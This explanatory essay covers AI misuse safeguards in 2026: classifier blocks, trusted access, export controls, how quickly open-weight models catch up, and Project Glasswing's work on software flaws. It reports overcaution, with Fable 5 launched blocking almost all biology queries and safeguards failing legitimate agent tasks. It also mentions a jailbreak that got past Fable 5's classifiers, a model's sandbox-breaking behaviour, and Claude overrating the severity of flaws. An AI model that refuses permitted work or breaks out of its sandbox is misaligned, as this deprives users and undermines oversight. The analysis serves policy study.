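| | People who get the model's full help | Expected successful attacks per year |
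|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 2.0 |
| Safeguards that take three weeks to get past | 10 | 0.65 |
| No AI model at all | 0 | 0.5 |

The model adds 1.5 expected attacks a year without safeguards and 0.15 with them, so the safeguards remove 90% of the uplift.

Suppose someone publishes a working jailbreak and all 100 people can use it. If the developer takes a year to fix it, the safeguards achieve nothing in that year. If the fix takes two weeks, the jailbreak adds only about 0.05 expected attacks. How quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as how strong the safeguards were to begin with, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep updating their estimate while the model is in use.

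The hardest numbers to obtain are how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, neither of which the red team can measure. The most persistent attackers are probably also the most capable, so deterring 90% of attackers may remove much less than 90% of the risk.

### How the blocks narrowed

Between July and November, Anthropic repeatedly reduced how often its classifiers intervened:

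| Date (2026) | Change | Effect Anthropic reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| July | Release of Opus 5 | About 85% fewer cyber interventions than on Fable 5 |
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Release of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, than on Fable 5 |
| November | Release of Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than on Fable 5.1 |

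Opus 5 could have looser limits because it was weaker at exploiting flaws. Anthropic let its users search source code for flaws, but still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic didn't require data retention for general use. Opus 5 also replaced Opus 4.8 in answering the biology questions that Fable 5 redirected, so users lost less when Fable 5 didn't answer.

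The August change affected ordinary users most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote its rules defining harmful biology requests, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then interpret a patient's lab results or help a student learn biology. It still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

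With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting everyone use its strongest public model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the 60% fall in cyber interventions to this decision. The fall therefore doesn't show that the classifier became 60% more accurate, because Anthropic meant to allow some requests in September that it had meant to block in June. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

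Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the figures for Fable 5.2 come from early testing. Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55%. If nearly all blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, this implies that about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

Two successive cuts of 60% leave 16% of the original cyber interventions (0.4 × 0.4). By this calculation, Fable 5.2 interrupts cybersecurity work about as rarely as Opus 5 did in July, though it is much more capable. The calculation is rough because Anthropic measured the two cuts on different products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders can't confirm that from the number of blocks, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

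### What the blocks cost legitimate users

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, so the rate could be much higher in some professions.

Suppose a model has a million sessions a week, 10,000 of them with biology researchers. If the classifiers intervene in 80% of the researchers' sessions, they affect 8,000 sessions, or 0.8% of the total. The model could be almost useless to biologists and still easily meet the 5% figure. Something close to this happened with Fable 5, which Anthropic later acknowledged it had launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

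The hidden limit on AI development shows the same effect with real figures. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent average traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share. Either way, the overall figure of 0.03% was a poor guide to how many of their own requests would be affected.

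Coding tests measure more directly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The underlying model is the same, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, which is about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could do. paddo objects that the lost tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap probably understates how often the safeguards intervened, because Opus 4.8 took over when they did and would have completed some of those tasks.

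How much blocking reduces performance depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific computing. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

A single mistaken intervention by the safeguards does the most damage in long tasks. A person who gets a weaker answer can rephrase the question, but an automated agent may be halfway through an hour of work. On AutomationBench, which tests routine business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. A company deciding whether to use such a model should therefore measure how many of its own tasks fail, rather than rely on the developer's figure for the share of sessions affected.

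Published figures also don't show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes. In biology, Anthropic reported how much the number of fallbacks fell, but calculating the false positive rate requires knowing how many harmless requests people make.

### Telling users apart

A better classifier can't solve every case, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. The only difference is whether the network's owner has given permission. Trusted access deals with this by checking the user instead of the text.

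Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for a working exploit, 990 from professionals and 10 from criminals. A classifier that uses only the text can block all of them or none. Suppose instead that the company blocks these requests by default but vets users, approving the people behind 80% of the professional requests and 1 in 100 of the criminal ones. It then blocks 99% of the misuse and 20% of the legitimate use. Assuming a block has the same effect on both groups, Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio rises from 1 to about 5.

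At first, Mythos 5 was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that Anthropic had formed in April. Organisations can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which is for security teams, or the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is for biomedical researchers and relaxes only the biology safeguards. A vetted vaccine researcher therefore doesn't get a hacking tool as well, which limits the damage if a criminal steals the account.

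Business customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that runs the model to scan their code for flaws and suggest fixes. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without letting them freely instruct the model to attack something.

Trusted access still excludes some legitimate users. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Hospitals abroad face the same criminals as American ones. Vetting also favours applicants with an employer and a record of similar work, so students, small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to qualify. Some may switch to open models, as some security researchers reportedly have.

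OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI went further and limited all of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This restriction was much less targeted than Fable 5's, because it also kept everyone else from using the model for harmless work such as writing or accounting. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "quite" the one the company thought optimal.

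### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. An access rule works only if the company can verify whatever the rule depends on. The limit on foreigners also cut off Americans, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect important software.

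Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

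The suspension lasted just under three weeks:

- 12 June: the government issues the order, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide.
- 26 June: the government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: the government lifts the controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns for users around the world.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government also set conditions. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department could bring the restrictions back.

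How serious the failure was depends on what Fable 5 provided that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and it concluded that the technique had exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it made the right comparison. It also says that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

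The company and the government had no shared way of judging a jailbreak's severity, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How easily someone can turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily an attacker can learn about it.

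If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of anything else. This rule applies the idea of marginal risk to a safeguard instead of a model. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw.

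### More than one barrier

Anthropic had expected some jailbreaks, so in addition to using classifiers, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, limited who could use the most dangerous abilities, and searched its records for misuse afterwards. If a classifier missed 1 attack in 100 and later monitoring missed 1 in 10, only 1 in 1,000 would escape both, provided the failures were unrelated. But the failures may be related, because a request disguised well enough to fool a classifier may also look innocent in the records. Monitoring also can't take back an answer that an attacker has already used, though it can stop the attacker from getting more.

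These layers all belong to one company. A comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI in August 2026 found that protection varied between companies and between domains. An attacker can therefore look for the provider with the weakest protection for a particular kind of attack.

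## How quickly a restricted ability spreads

An attacker who can't get past any company's safeguards can wait for someone to release an equally capable model without them. A restriction therefore delays misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly others can reproduce the ability.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

It gets cheaper every year to train a model with a particular ability, while the most advanced models of the day, known as the frontier, get more expensive. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown trace much of this to the same cause. Chips turn money into computing power, or compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance:

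performance = f(g(money spent))

Here g is the compute that the money buys, and f is the performance that this compute produces. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less (the "access effect") and a given budget buys a better model (the "performance effect").

Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given standard of image recognition about every nine months. The compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If both trends hold for four years, the cost falls by a factor of about 160 (2^(48/9) × 2^(48/24)), so a $100 million training run would cost about $620,000. The price of training one image classifier fell even faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Other abilities may get cheaper at a different rate.

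The largest developers use these savings to build better models, and they also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. These developers therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and they have better models by the time smaller groups can afford that ability.

Followers catch up completely, however, if an ability stops improving or further improvement stops being useful. Specialised models can also need little training compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's, so a dangerous biological tool might not come from one of the largest companies.

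Using a model gets cheaper too. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and later about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### Ways around the cost of training

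Most people who want an ability don't have to train a model themselves, because when a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the trained model for free. Licences that limit its use are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to military use in China, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

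Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, makes it cheaper for a rival to catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The article suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at writing exploits. This is speculative but plausible, because a rival can't train on answers that a company's filters block. If it is right, blocking an ability for most users also slows its spread.

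Theft gives the thief the whole model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so theft leads to wide access only if someone then sells or publishes the weights.

Finally, a model can gain abilities after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three sources of such gains:

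- More compute while answering. With a technique for combining many attempts, a model with only 4 billion parameters performed on par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.
- Tools and other software built around the model, known as a scaffold. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, became the first of its kind to discover a zero day.
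- Restricted data, such as unpublished research on pathogens. In some cases, specialised data has improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

Few people have restricted data, but a scaffold is easy to copy once someone has published its design. So a dangerous ability can suddenly become widely available in models that people downloaded months earlier.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

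Researchers measure how quickly abilities spread by matching each open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well. The lag is the time between the two releases.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best models overall, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. The lag has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

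Two government bodies have measured cyber abilities separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched closed models that were four months older, and on the networks it matched closed models that were almost seven months older. AISI had earlier found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models.

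The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model from February and its general abilities similar to those of one from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
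| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It's unclear whether cyber abilities spread faster or slower than general ones. Figures from Epoch AI and CAISI support opposite answers, though the two organizations used different tests and often different models. About half a year, give or take a couple of months, is a fair summary for both kinds of ability.

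The lag estimates are also less precise than they look. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score includes both of those scores, so the lag could be five months or eight, depending on which model is treated as its equal.

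The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test, where three leading American models scored 81% to 90%. On a private test, it scored 42% and they scored 61% to 80%. However, AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

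### Knowledge spreads before reliability

A model can match the frontier on easy tasks long before it does so on hard ones. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting known browser flaws, but it never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

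Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the remaining gap seems to have less to do with knowledge of cybersecurity than with staying on track through a long operation.

This difference protects a target less than it may seem to. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). AISI estimated that a full run on its networks cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2. But the simulated network had no defenders, whereas failed attempts against a real company might alert someone.

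### No separate lag for biology

No comparable measurement seems to exist for dangerous biological abilities. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio states in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that closed models are around four months ahead. The number appears to come from Epoch AI's general index, which the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), lists among its references.

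*BioStudyBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring ability in biology. On 25 biomedical data analysis tasks, open-weight models passed 70% on average and closed models 89%. But that gap can't be converted into a lag in months, and the tasks are unrelated to weapons. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

The evidence on safeguards is better. SecureBio wrote 398 questions about hazardous biology that models should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Users can therefore easily access whatever biological abilities open-weight models have.

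### The case for non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous ability from spreading to more people or states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a policy for AI, modelled on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It targets terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these groups too unpredictable to be deterred by threats of retaliation, and therefore argue that governments should limit what they can do.

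The first of the proposal's three parts, compute security, treats advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the owners said. Chips could also estimate their own location and shut down if someone smuggled them across a border. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the compute used to train a model predicts its test scores well. They expect these measures to leave fewer working chips in the wrong hands, even if enforcement is imperfect.

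Information security protects the weights of dangerous models from hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who might publish the weights on principle. They think stopping a superpower is implausible. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send that talent abroad. They also think theft by a rival superpower could be much less dangerous than publication, which would give everyone the model permanently.

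AI security covers safeguards against malicious users, such as the classifiers and vetting that companies already use.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe China could have its own reasons to cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials, since neither country wanted terrorists to get them. The strongest argument for the whole proposal is that some mistakes are permanent. No later policy could take back a published model that could help a small group start a pandemic.

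### Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but thinks the proposal aims at the wrong kind of target. A policy can have a frontier target, meaning whichever models are the most advanced at the time, or a fixed-capability target, meaning one ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage.

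Chip controls suit the most advanced models, because only a few organisations can build the data centres needed to train them. But any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a government has to watch more and more people to restrict it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about how much power such controls would give the state.

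Puri's estimates support Toner's point, at least for fraud and disinformation. Common business and research uses of AI, such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns Puri simulated. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the legitimate work too. Toner's point is weaker for abilities that still require a very large model.

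Toner thinks it is valuable that the best models currently stay closed for months or years before open equivalents appear, and she supports limited, targeted efforts to extend that time. But she rejects the aim of preventing access indefinitely. She suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation would also settle for a delay of a year or two, in which case the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

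She proposes instead to make good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During this time, companies and governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer is longer if wide access comes later or if warning comes earlier, for instance from uplift studies. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

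She acknowledges that this could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Even a single threat could leave too little time to respond, especially if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open-weight models much better at hacking.

### A worked example of the buffer

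In the simplest version, exposure is the time between wide access to an ability and the completion of the defences:

exposure = preparation time − adaptation buffer

If the defences are ready before access becomes wide, the exposure is zero. In this invented example, warning comes 9 months before wide access and the defences take 24 months to build. Society could delay access by 6 months, cut the preparation time by 9 months, or do both.

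| | Buffer | Preparation time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Delay access by 6 months | 15 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| Prepare faster | 9 months | 15 months | 6 months |
| Do both | 15 months | 15 months | None |

The calculation assumes that work on the defences starts as soon as the warning comes. If everyone waits for the first attacks instead, society is exposed for the full 24 months. Delaying access by 6 months then postpones the exposure without shortening it, though the delay may still prevent some harm in the meantime.

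Getting the warning 6 months earlier would help as much as delaying access by 6 months, without blocking any legitimate use. But early warnings are less certain, and a hospital may not want to spend money on a threat that might never appear.

The real buffer can be longer or shorter than the measured lag. If the warning comes when a closed model is released, a lag of 4 to 7 months and a preparation time of 24 months would leave society exposed for 17 to 20 months. In biology, the warning may come late. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that experts had a fairly clear idea of what a dangerous cyber model would look like, whereas biological abilities will probably become dangerous gradually, with no obvious threshold. A government could lose months of the buffer debating whether it had begun.

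### What the calculation leaves out

Access spreads gradually. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A criminal group can rent servers, but a teenager with a laptop has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware suggests the wait could be about a year. If organised groups in the example get access after 9 months and individuals after 21, society is exposed to the groups for 15 months but to individuals for only 3. Defences also arrive gradually, so some organisations will be safe long before others.

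Attackers need time to learn, most clearly in biology, where they have to do laboratory work. This delay is less reassuring for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool by autumn 2025. Proofpoint's finding of careless AI use suggests that less skilled attackers may take longer, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer. They will also have less to learn as models do more of the work. Kimi K3 needed only an instruction and a way into the network to carry out its one complete attack.

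Defenders may keep better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and could run more copies at once. The cyber tests support the first suggestion, since closed models are still well ahead on the hardest tasks. SecureBio says Anthropic gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses by releasing Mythos early to selected companies and agencies.

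Defenders' advantage in numbers is less secure because open-weight models are cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker using DeepSeek could make about 45 attempts for each one by a defender using Opus 4.5. A better model also helps defenders less in biology, where designing a vaccine quickly makes little difference if testing and manufacturing it still take months.

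## Preparing software and infrastructure for AI-assisted attacks

The time before attackers gain a new ability helps only if defenders use it, which in cybersecurity mainly means fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. The project is a good case for studying how much a head start helps, because Anthropic publishes separate counts for several stages of the work.

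### From a flaw to an installed fix

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, cryptographic software that runs in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. The developers of wolfSSL have fixed the flaw. Work on a flaw like this has six stages:

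1. Discovery: a person or a model notices a possible flaw.
2. Confirmation: someone reproduces it, checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. Report: the finder privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
4. Repair: the maintainers write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else.
5. Release: they publish a new version, and companies that build on the software add it to their own products.
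6. Installation: the owner of each device installs the update.

Finding software flaws is the step that AI has sped up the most. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Confirming that a flaw is real still depends heavily on people. By October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

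Models can also write fixes, and many Glasswing members use them to do so. But according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that a bad fix can create a new flaw. Someone therefore has to check the model's work. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported. If the average covers only finished repairs, the typical wait is probably much longer.

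AI helps least with installing updates. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner, and then has to find a time when no patient needs the machine. A power company may run the same controllers for decades and be unable to stop them for an update. Some old devices no longer get updates. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

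### Who got the head start

The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

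In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) reports that in October the company recruited 11 firms to help bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems.

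Starting with large suppliers makes sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that uses Windows can get the fix. But each hospital still has to install it, and Glasswing doesn't provide people to do that.

### How many flaws were found, fixed and installed

Within about a month, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

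By July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software have produced far fewer confirmed flaws but are much better documented. The open-source figures below come from Anthropic (2026), whose public dashboard covers findings since November 2025.

| Stage | Glasswing partners, April to July | Open-source software, to 2 November |
|---|---|---|
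| Possible flaws | No overall count | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | No overall count | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | At least 129,000 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | Often unnecessary, since partners own the code | 5,087 |
| Fixed | No overall count | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The open-source rows can include reports that skipped the previous stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some of those reports may be wrong. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't plan to fix.

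The backlog of unfixed flaws has grown. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, the share with a known fix had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The real backlog is smaller than these counts, because some reports need no fix and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

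Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used an older model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These companies have paid staff who can change the code directly, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

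The partner figures are harder to assess. Anthropic surveyed only some partners and said that more than 33,000 of the verified flaws were serious. It expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Five times 33,000 is 165,000, more than all the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had verified (about 134,500). Either the 134,500 total is also a large undercount, or "impact" means something other than the number of serious flaws.

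### What outside critics found

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure".

That judgement is too harsh. Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, which gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose from 421 fixes to 629. Anthropic should explain why its two records differ so much. Maintainers could hardly have fixed most of the 37,966 possible flaws anyway, since Anthropic had told them about only 5,087.

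Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws more than once. Garrity instead took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) has better evidence that Anthropic reported some flaws too late. It identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

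The criticism of Claude's severity ratings is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings could spend their time on the wrong flaws.

Bad reports also take up time. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had judged 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The curl reports came through OSS Scanner, a service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. Experts have also examined curl closely for years, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects.

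Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already get more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that keep up with verified, serious ones. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's objection that Glasswing is shifting the work of checking reports onto the people it promised to help. The objection is fair where the reports are poor, though projects have to sign up for the scanner.

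Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the 442 with similar flaws that others found and published in the same months.

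In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier raised a more basic objection, that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this. For each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that outsiders can later use to check the published details. Outsiders have no such check on the 129,000 flaws that partners verified.

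### When publication outpaces repair

People who find flaws usually give maintainers a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish the details. The deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report. Publication lets users protect themselves, but it also reveals the flaws to attackers.

Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix 12, in the order they arrive. The queue grows by 8 a month, so after four and a half months it holds 36 flaws, or three months of work. From then on, the project will miss a 90-day disclosure deadline on every new report. With a 30-day deadline, it reaches this point after six weeks. Using a model to find more flaws would then give attackers a steady supply of published flaws that nobody has fixed.

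The project can avoid the worst outcome by fixing serious flaws first. If 5 of the 20 monthly reports are serious, it has time to fix all of them before the deadline. But this works only if the project can tell which reports are serious, and Claude's inflated ratings make that harder.

A fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI makes this faster. Anyone who hasn't installed the update may then be in more danger than before its release.

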